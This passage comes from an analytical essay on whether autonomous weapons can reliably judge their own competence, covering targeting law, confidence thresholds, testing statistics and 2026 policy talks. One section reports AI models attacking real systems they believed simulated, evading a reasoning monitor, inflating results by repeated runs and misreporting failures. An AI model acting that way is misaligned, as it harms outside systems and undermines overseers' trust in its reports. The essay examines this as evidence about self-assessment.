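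None of these articles sets a numerical limit. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law requires combatants to make reasonable, good-faith judgments based on information they have or should have. It doesn't hold them strictly liable for every civilian they harm.

A belief needs a basis to be reasonable, even if it turns out to be correct. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of a combatant who sees Médecins Sans Frontières treating someone and concludes that the person is a civilian. The conclusion happens to be correct, but the combatant isn't justified in believing it, because the organisation also treats wounded fighters. Similarly, a weapon that correctly identifies a tank, but relies on a confidence score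 that no longer indicates how likely the identification is to be correct, hits a lawful target by luck.

The United States is not a party to the protocol. Trumbull writes that the rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets bind it as customary law, but the rules on doubt are less settled. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 edition is closer to the protocol and instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

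Scholars also disagree about whether attackers must presume civilian status in case of doubt. Grimal and Pollard (2020) reject the ICRC's position that they must, partly because they think its guidance can give civilian objects more protection than human combatants. The Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) defends the rule as straightforward and protective. The argument against self-certification holds either way, because even a commander who is allowed to attack in doubtful cases has to act on information about the target, and a score with an unknown error rate provides very little.

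*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction and hold the weapons to the wrong standard. The principle forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks directed at civilians. If it forbids nothing more, a weapon that hits a bus by mistake hasn't necessarily violated it, which is a good reason not to treat every error as a crime. But Article 57 requires whoever sends the weapon to verify the target before the attack, whether or not a mistake follows.

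### Whether a confidence score can settle doubt

Some lawyers think armed forces could quantify doubt. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, notes that the protocol gives no clear guidance on how certain an attacker must be. He proposes that armed forces set a threshold, for example 80% certainty that a presumed civilian is not a civilian. The threshold could vary with the situation, type of target and possible harm to civilians, but could never be below 50%, because the attacker would then be more uncertain than certain.

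A fixed confidence threshold for firing would require commanders to decide beforehand how much doubt they accept, and investigators could later check whether a weapon had followed the rule. But the rule works only if, where the weapon is operating, about 80% of the objects scored at 80% are lawful targets.

A score can lose this meaning when tanks become rarer. If their share of vehicles falls from half to one in ten, an image with a score of 80% has a 31% probability of showing a tank. The weapon would follow the 80% rule and fire at a vehicle that is probably a truck, although the true probability that it is a tank is below Vestner's minimum.

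A score for "tank" or "truck" also does not measure the doubt that Article 52(3) describes. A recogniser can give "school bus" a very high score without providing any evidence about whether the bus is carrying soldiers.

### People also misjudge themselves

Soldiers can be confident and wrong, and nobody calculates an error bound for a tired gunner at dusk. It seems inconsistent to require a machine to give a guarantee that no person could give, particularly if the machine makes fewer mistakes. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* adds that reliability depends on the task, the setting and the crew as well as the equipment. It recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones.

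Comparing crews that have the autonomous weapon with crews that don't is right, and it is compatible with the argument. If tests in the relevant conditions show that crews with the weapon hit fewer wrong targets, a commander has good reason to use it. That reason comes from the tests, and the weapon's own estimate of its reliability adds nothing to them unless people have tested that estimate too.

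A gunner with no evidence except a feeling of certainty would be no better placed than the weapon, but gunners usually have other evidence. They can radio a colleague, wait for a better view or remember from a briefing that the enemy has captured tanks. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a drone that normally has a human operator and separate intelligence as well as its own classifier. If it loses communications and has only the classifier left, its identification may no longer be justified, and it may have to withdraw. A gunner who is cut off also loses some of their other evidence.

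Copies of one network also share all their blind spots, whereas gunners share only some, as the separately written interceptor programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single successful disguise could therefore defeat every weapon that carries the network.

### Ships, trenches and other restricted settings

In some settings, conditions vary so little that it is reasonable to assume a restricted shift. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. Sari describes how it searches for targets, tracks them, fires and assesses the result without operator input during the engagement. A crew under missile attack may have no time to approve each shot, so an argument that ruled out Phalanx would be hard to accept.

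The argument does not rule out an automatic gun that defends a warship against missiles. Few things fly towards a warship as a missile does, and the crew can know whether civilian aircraft are nearby before switching the gun on. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use existing autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships where civilians are absent, often with a person supervising. People impose this restriction when they choose where to use the weapons. If the ship moved into busy airspace, the gun's past record would no longer justify leaving it on, and the crew would have to notice this.

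Restricting the area where a weapon operates can limit harm even if its recogniser is useless. If one object in a thousand in the area is civilian, a weapon that strikes only what it aims at can hit at most one civilian object for every thousand objects present. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* similarly compares shelling a purely military trench with sending an autonomous system to clear it within a short period. The comparison is reasonable for civilians, but the trench may also contain wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects and whom restricting the area cannot exclude.

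Trumbull's main example shows how much a weapon's reliability depends on the setting. He imagines a drone that recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Among 100 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, it would strike 99 armoured vehicles and one bus. Among 10 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, about half of its strikes would hit buses.

The drone's confidence couldn't indicate which of these places the drone was in. Trumbull instead relies on the commander. A Pentagon directive already requires designers to allow for commanders' control over such weapons. The commander could use the drone at night, when school buses are empty, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are probably parked. These measures use facts about school buses that don't depend on the classifier.

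But flying at night is also a distribution shift. If the testers measured the 99% and the 10% in daylight, both figures could be different at night. Hitting an empty bus is still much better than hitting a full one, but the drone might start to mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles. The commander would also need test results from night flights.

The ICRC warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use autonomous weapons and what they use them against. The long record of using these weapons to defend ships is weak evidence of how well a drone will perform when it hunts vehicles along a road.

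### Worst-case theorems and detectors that often work

An impossibility theorem shows that no method works in every possible world, but a weapon only has to work in the actual one. Similar theorems apply to ordinary machine learning, which is still very useful. Some self-checks also have good records. One family of pretrained networks separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC above 98%, and Rosenfeld and Garg's looser error bounds held for at least 99% of the shifts they tested. Engineers could reason that a self-check that has worked under many different shifts will probably work under the next one.

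This reasoning is legitimate and is the most serious challenge to the argument. But it needs a lot of evidence, because the relevant sample size is the number of shifts, not the number of images. Ten thousand images from one new sensor would count as a single shift. By Geifman and El-Yaniv's counting formula, engineers would need to test 342 independently chosen shifts without a failure to show that a self-check fails under at most 2% of shifts, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misled.

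The next shift also has to be like a random draw from the same population as the tested ones. Weather in a region with good records may roughly meet this condition, but an enemy who watches which disguises work and copies them is unlikely to.

Even a successful record wouldn't amount to self-certification, because somebody would have to collect images under each shift, label them correctly and count the failures. The weapon would then rely on that work, much as a thermometer relies on its calibration in a laboratory.

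### Assumptions in other engineering

All engineering depends on assumptions. Bridge designers assume a maximum load without having to prove that a heavier vehicle will never cross. Ordinary weapons have limits too. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that a rifle that works well in a temperate forest may jam in a sandy desert. It also notes that anti-radiation missiles home in on the strongest radio source they detect and generally cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. When one hits a civilian transmitter, the article blames the people who fired it in the wrong place, because the missile's behaviour was entirely predictable.

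People can check these assumptions. A driver can know the weight of a lorry, a soldier can see sand, and a commander can find out whether there are civilian transmitters nearby. Many assumptions behind self-checks are harder to examine. For example, nobody can tell by looking at a battlefield whether images have the same relation to labels as before, or whether unfamiliar images are never concentrated close to familiar ones.

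Engineers can replace part of such an assumption with a measurement. If tests show that a recogniser works at radar angles between 20° and 40°, an instrument on the weapon can confirm that the current angle is within that range, but not that everything else is the same as in the tests. This limit matters more when engineers have a poor understanding of what makes the recogniser fail, as they often do with neural networks.

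### The cost of holding fire

A weapon that holds fire too readily also costs lives, because the tank it spares may go on to kill people. From this point of view, requiring a certificate gives too much weight to one kind of mistake. Suppose that leaving a real target in place causes harm $V$, striking a wrong object causes harm $C$, and $p$ is the probability that the object is a real target. Firing causes less expected harm than holding if

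$$(1-p)\,C < p\,V, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C}{V+C}.$$

If a wrong strike is nine times as harmful as a missed target, the weapon should fire when $p$ exceeds 90%. If a missed target is four times as harmful as a wrong strike, it should fire when $p$ exceeds 20%, which is well below Vestner's legal minimum. The formula uses the best available estimate of $p$ and doesn't require a guarantee.

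But a shift can make $p$ itself inaccurate. When tanks became rarer in the earlier example, the true probability for the blurred image fell from 90% to 50%, while its score stayed the same. If a wrong strike is nine times as harmful as a missed target, firing on such images would cause nine times as much expected harm as holding fire.

An uncertain estimate may still be enough when holding fire risks very great harm. If the threshold is 20% and $p$ is at least 30% under every plausible shift, firing is the better choice even though nobody knows $p$ precisely. This is probably the best argument for firing automatically at incoming missiles. The acceptable error rate can therefore sometimes be high, but someone still has to establish the 30% lower bound.

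Holding fire doesn't always mean leaving the target alone. The weapon may be able to contact an operator, approach from another angle or pass the location to another unit. Jamming removes some of these options and strengthens the objection to holding fire, since a weapon that must always request help is useless against an enemy who can block the request.

### Whether more capable models will know their limits

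Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers that choose from a fixed list, but a more capable model might judge its own reliability better. It could notice that it was viewing vehicles from overhead, reason about how they look from there, and allow for snow or for the enemy's use of captured tanks. Broader training also makes some new conditions familiar. In the ConfidenceBench tests described earlier, the larger model in each generation judged its answers better than the smaller one. These advantages could reduce the number of shifts that cause trouble.

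More capable systems don't remove the two-worlds problem, in which the same evidence fits two different situations. If a captured tank looks the same as an enemy tank, even a perfect reasoner can only estimate the odds, and to do that it needs to know how many tanks have recently changed hands in the area. Capability can help a system use its evidence better, but several investigations in 2026 found that highly capable models could misuse even plentiful evidence about their situation or their own work.

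In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its environment a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

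Anthropic then showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate instances of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These instances were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, so the model could interpret the evidence but did so badly in the middle of the task. When researchers edited the record to make the signs clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

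Another model, used internally for research, spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It eventually recognised the mistake and ended its attack, but in most reruns it continued attacking. This result is discouraging for self-checks because the model investigated its conditions and still reached the wrong answer.

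The reasoning could also mislead a separate check. Anthropic found that automated monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A weapon's self-check could fail similarly if it relied on the recogniser's explanation of what it had detected. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught Mythos 5's behaviour.

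The incidents are only indirect evidence about weapons. In the exercises, the models were told to attack computer systems, not to identify vehicles, and Anthropic now thinks it was too quick to assume that the models believed what they wrote. Newer models also did better. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious, partly because none had combined signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

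Models also have trouble judging their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability doesn't reduce models' bias towards their own output and can increase it. The output they favour may still need correction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

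*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities. A weapon would make a similar mistake if it treated a fault in its own sensor as a fact about the target.

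A system's self-report can also mislead when the system has the relevant information. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way of training models. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. People had to check both models' work before they could use it.

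All these tests involve language models working on code, research or text, so they don't measure how well a future model would recognise targets. They are still evidence against the expectation that more capable models will automatically judge themselves accurately. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, calls generative and agentic AI highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because it can't reliably verify itself. She prefers strict testing to a ban and recommends that governments build physical test ranges, because self-driving cars have shown that real-world trials are essential for finding hidden failures. Testers on such a range would know what each target was, so they could check the model's judgment of its own answers.

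## What a self-check can do in a weapon, and what has to come from outside

A self-check can make a weapon safer even if it can't establish that the weapon is reliable. How much it helps depends on what the weapon would do without the check and on what people already know about how the weapon performs in the conditions it will meet. Official rules on autonomous weapons touch on both questions but leave much unsettled.

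### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

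The directive also repeats a 2020 principle that the Pentagon will build AI able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". The wording doesn't make clear whether the AI must do this alone or whether its operators may do part of it. No weapon could fully do it alone, because a truck can look exactly like a tank to its sensor.

Other provisions fit the second reading better. Before the armed forces may field most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime exists to identify changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures. This description is close to a definition of distribution shift. The branch of the armed forces that owns the weapon must arrange the monitoring to find out when the weapon needs more testing. A weapon also needs a new review if its intended environment, its targets or the enemy's expected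 countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the officials' approval.

Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive it for urgent military need.

The directive sets no maximum error rate, although it assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Its definition of failure covers decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Under the directive, developers should reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still achieves its mission, and explicitly should not seek the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

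These rules may already have changed. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that significantly reducing safeguards in the update would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Basic terms are also in dispute, and Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update.

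### Limits a weapon can measure

The directive mentions time and place in the same sentence as other constraints, but a weapon can't check them all in the same way.

| Constraint | How the weapon checks it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 30 minutes | Clock | The clock breaks |
| Stay within a 2 km square | Navigation receiver | The enemy jams or fakes the signal |
| Fire only at sensor angles covered in tests | Angle sensor | The sensor is faulty, or something else has changed |
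| Fire only while the recogniser's error rate is below 2% | Inference from images and scores | The shift breaks the assumptions behind the inference |

For the first three constraints, the weapon compares an instrument's reading with a number that a person chose beforehand. Instruments fail too, but engineers can test them separately, and a fault in the clock doesn't make the weapon more likely to mistake a truck for a tank. Designers can also choose what happens after a fault, such as ending the mission if the weapon can no longer determine its position.

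No instrument measures the recogniser's current error rate. An instrument can confirm that one condition, such as the sensor angle, is within the tested range, but not that everything else has stayed the same. A developer can therefore meet the directive's requirement on time and place with ordinary engineering, but a requirement to stop when the recogniser has become unreliable would need the system to certify its own competence, which it cannot do reliably.

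### The Geneva text

Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

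Earlier drafts included more on reliability. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, proposed that states limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance through machine learning during the mission. By July 2026 the draft required adequate predictability and reliability in how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records. The ICRC called the requirements for reliability and for testing in realistic and variable environments essential to meaningful human control.

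The final report doesn't contain the reliability requirement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it removes all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text. The report keeps the principle that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair also described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Anticipating the effects of a target recogniser seems to require knowing roughly how often it errs in those circumstances, but the chair's summary didn't mention error rates.

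States already interpret the provisions on control differently. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said before the adoption that the text permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised, and doesn't require constant direct human control. On that reading, the text might allow a weapon to fire because of a favourable self-check, as long as it stayed within limits a person had set.

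The convention's parties decided on 21 November 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported, but they didn't commit to binding rules. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including a majority of the convention's parties, but any party can block a decision. Russia's delegate had told a preparatory meeting that no convincing arguments existed for more restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The talks have therefore produced no binding standard of reliability for autonomous weapons, though the law of armed conflict still applies to them.

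### Permission and veto

Suppose a weapon would get 200 of 1,000 engagements wrong. A self-check stops 70% of the errors and 10% of the correct decisions, which leaves 60 wrong shots and 720 right ones. The share of wrong shots falls from 20% to 7.7%. If the check stops only 20% of the errors after a new shift, 160 wrong shots remain alongside the 720 right ones, and 18.2% of shots are wrong.

In general, let $e$ be the share of engagements that would be wrong, $c$ the share of errors that the check stops and $a$ the share of correct decisions that it stops. The share of wrong shots among those fired is

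$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-a)}.$$

The check lowers this share whenever $c$ is greater than $a$, so it still helps after the shift in the example. But tests can't establish $c$ for a shift nobody has foreseen, and the shift will probably raise $e$ as well. If half of all engagements would now be wrong and the check stops only 20% of errors, 47% of the shots are wrong.

Whether to rely on such a check depends on its role. A veto can only cancel shots that commanders already have other good reasons to allow. A permission allows shots that the weapon would otherwise hold or refer to an operator. The same check, with the same error rates, can serve either purpose:

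| Wrong shots per 1,000 possible engagements | Without the check | Check stops 70% of errors | Check stops 20% of errors | Check stops nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used as a veto | 200 | 60 | 160 | 200 |
| Used as a permission | 0 | 60 | 160 | 200 |

If a veto fails completely, the weapon is as dangerous as it would have been without the check, and the commander should already have judged that risk acceptable. A permission that fails completely causes 200 wrong strikes that would not have happened otherwise. But a permission is more useful when it works, because without it the weapon would hold fire and hit no real targets.

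If everything else stays the same, a veto can't add a wrong shot, but it can increase the share of shots that are wrong if it stops a larger fraction of correct decisions than of errors. For example, if 20% of shots would be wrong without the check, and it stops 5% of errors and 10% of correct decisions, the share rises to 20.9%. The hospital models described earlier, which were more certain about corrupted records than about genuine ones, show that a check can fail in this way.

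A check can also become a reason to use a weapon, without any change to the software. Suppose commanders will accept at most 10% wrong shots, and the weapon's rate is 20% without the check and 7.7% with it, if the check works as tested. A commander who sends the weapon because of the lower figure is relying on the check to make the weapon acceptable, even though the check can only cancel shots. That may be reasonable if engineers have tested the recogniser and the check together in the same conditions. Otherwise, the weapon should meet the standard without counting the check's effect.

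Vetoes also have military disadvantages. This one blocks 80 correct shots in every 1,000 engagements, and an enemy who found out what triggers it could paint its tanks to trigger it. If the weapon refers doubtful cases to an operator, as the American directive allows, the operator receives 220 cases, of which 140 are errors. Reviewing them is a good use of the operator's attention if the radio link works and there is time to look.

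### Machines that describe their own competence

In DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, mentioned at the start, the machine was to assess its own competence and report the result to a human partner. It might report that a recogniser is right 95% of the time in daylight and 60% in fog.

Engineers can obtain those two figures only from trials in which they know the right answers. The machine's part is to recognise which of the tested conditions it is in. This is useful, and fairly easy for fog. But if the trials were classified only by weather, the machine will report 95% on a sunny day even when the enemy has repainted every truck. An advantage of sending the report to a person rather than straight to the trigger is that the person may know about the paint and can discount the figure.

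In another approach, studied mostly in robotics as machine self-confidence, a robot simulates its task many times in its own model of the world and reports how often the outcome is acceptable. A delivery robot that arrives on time in 950 of 1,000 simulated journeys reports 95%. If the model leaves out ice on the road, none of the simulated journeys include it. Researchers therefore also consider how good the model is and how the robot has done on similar tasks, and some have the robot repeat its assessment when its observations differ from the model's predictions.

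The last idea works well for driving because the robot soon detects whether its wheels have slipped. A weapon can similarly compare its predicted and actual flight paths, but it gets no comparable feedback about whether the vehicle in its camera is a tank, even after it explodes.

The October 2025 review by Hodge and colleagues considers detectors of unfamiliar inputs as part of safety assurance, in which engineers build a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A detector can support one step of that argument, the claim that the system notices certain kinds of unfamiliar input at a measured rate. Engineers also need evidence about errors on the inputs the detector accepts, and a safe response when it raises an alarm. A car can slow down and stop, and a drone can often fly on without firing, but a missile in the last seconds of flight has few options. This is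 one reason the 2025 Geneva draft asked for weapons that people can deactivate in time or that can destroy or disable themselves.

### Limits on place, time and target

If a self-check can't justify trusting a weapon, people need another reason to trust it. The simplest way to get one is to reduce the number of things the weapon could hit by mistake.

The American directive classes some homing missiles as semi-autonomous, although they lock on to a target only after launch. Their users follow procedures to make it as likely as possible that when the seeker switches on, only targets the operator has selected are in its field of view. The recogniser then has little opportunity to select a wrong target. Under the directive, "any tank of this model" doesn't count as an operator's selection, because such a tank could turn up anywhere.

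A short time limit protects against information that goes out of date. Suppose a reconnaissance drone sees no civilian vehicles in an area, and on average one enters every hour, at random. The probability that at least one has entered is 15% after ten minutes but 99.8% after six hours. The time limit also restricts the harm from any other wrong assumption if jamming prevents the commander from recalling the weapon.

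Limits on targets can remove one kind of shift. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers and stops being one when it returns to ordinary service, but its appearance doesn't change. A recogniser can't detect that change in status, but it doesn't need to if a rule excludes buses. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text included the restriction, and the ICRC asked the experts to restore it after the July 2026 draft omitted it.

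All these limits depend on information that may be wrong. The reconnaissance drone may have missed a bus under some trees, or a family may drive into the area a minute after launch. A list of permitted targets does not stop the recogniser from mistaking a bus for a tank. Tighter limits reduce these risks but make the weapon less useful against an enemy that moves.

### Tests in the same conditions

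Engineers can estimate how often the recogniser makes such mistakes from trials with known targets. If $n$ independent trials produce no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at $3/n$, with 95% confidence. It follows from the counting formula given earlier, $(1-b)^n = \delta$. For a small error rate $b$, this gives approximately

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{b}.$$

With $\delta = 5\%$, the logarithm is 3.0, so 3,000 trials without an error support a limit of 1 error in 1,000. The stricter $\delta$ of one in a thousand used in earlier examples would require about 6,900 trials. Errors during the trials raise the number needed for the same 95% claim:

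| Errors in the trials | Trials needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

Engineers have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If they keep testing after each error until the total looks good enough, the 95% figure no longer holds.

Testers also have to decide what to count. Showing the weapon 3,000 tanks doesn't test whether it would fire at a bus. To put a limit on how often it makes that mistake, they need 3,000 trials with civilian vehicles. If the weapon fires at none, they may state that it attacks at most 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles like those in the trials. If it encounters 500 of them on each mission, that rate still allows an average of one mistaken strike every two missions. In an area where it encounters only five, the rate allows one every 200 missions, so combining tests with a limit on where the weapon is used protects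 civilians better than either does alone.

The main weakness is that the result applies only to the conditions in the trials. Three ranges of sensor angle, four kinds of weather, three kinds of ground, and day or night make 72 combinations, and running 3,000 trials for each would take 216,000 trials. Engineers could instead spread 3,000 trials over all 72, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 would then hold only for that mixture. Each combination would have about 42 trials, which support a limit of only about 7%, and that weaker limit would apply to a weapon that spent its whole mission in one combination.

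Networks of sensors and weapons add to the combinations that need testing. EJIL: Talk! points out that different parts of a network may detect, validate and attack a target, so people may not know in advance which combination will form the weapon. In the 2021 Air Force test, the program did poorly under changed conditions that included a different sensor. Testers would need to treat each pairing of sensor and recogniser as a new condition, or commanders would have to forbid untested pairings.

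Updates cause a similar difficulty. The American directive requires tests to show that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, which is sensible when the enemy keeps changing its disguises. But a retrained recogniser can make new mistakes, so its predecessor's 3,000 trials aren't automatically evidence that the new version works. Repeating them at 100 a day takes a month, while the enemy can repaint a truck in an afternoon. The directive calls for simulation wherever feasible to check later changes. Simulated trials are much faster, but performance in a simulator can be a poor guide to performance on real images, as in the radar study described earlier.

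### Signals independent of the recogniser

A weapon can also require confirmation from a source that doesn't use the recogniser's images or training data. A receiver might pick up the radio emissions of a particular military radar, or a ground unit might report that a column of tanks has turned on to a certain road. Either source can reveal a mistake that the recogniser made with high confidence.

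The signal has to be right in the cases where the recogniser is wrong. Suppose a heat sensor wrongly confirms 5% of trucks as tanks. If its mistakes were independent of the recogniser's, it would let through 10 of the 200 errors in the earlier example. But the recogniser may mostly mistake heavy trucks for tanks, and heavy trucks also have large, hot engines. If the sensor therefore wrongly confirms 60% of the trucks that the recogniser gets wrong, it lets through 120 errors. As with the separately built models described earlier, testers have to measure how often the two fail together in the conditions where the weapon will operate.

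An enemy can also imitate a signal. A cheap transmitter can reproduce a radar's emissions, and a heater can make a decoy look as if its engine is running. Missing signals can mislead too. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded challenge, but a weapon that treated silence as proof of hostility would attack any with a broken transponder. It's safer to require a positive sign that the object is a target and to treat a friendly reply as a reason to hold fire.

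### A human decision

A person can use evidence that the weapon lacks, such as a report of captured tanks or a telephone call from a village. Suppose an operator reviews the 780 engagements that passed the self-check in the earlier example, 60 of which are errors. If the operator rejects half of the errors and 5% of the correct decisions, 30 errors and 684 correct decisions remain, and the error rate falls from 7.7% to 4.2%. If the operator approves everything, the error rate stays at 7.7%.

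How well operators can check the weapon's judgment depends on what they can see and how much time they have. An operator who sees only a blurred image marked "tank, 97%" has little more information than the weapon and a strong reason to agree with it. The tendency to trust a machine's output too readily is called automation bias, and the 2025 Geneva draft asked states to take measures against it. The self-check can make this bias worse, because an operator may assume that any case that reaches the screen has already passed a test. Showing the operator a second sensor's view, or asking for a judgment before revealing the machine's answer, would make the review more independent but slower.

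"Human judgment" also doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each target. The American directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines autonomous weapons as those that need no further operator intervention after activation. Türkiye's reading of the Geneva text likewise allows authorisation in advance. The human decision is then the choice of area, time and permitted targets before launch, based on what the person knows at that moment. If the radio link later fails, news of captured tanks or approaching civilians can no longer reach the weapon.
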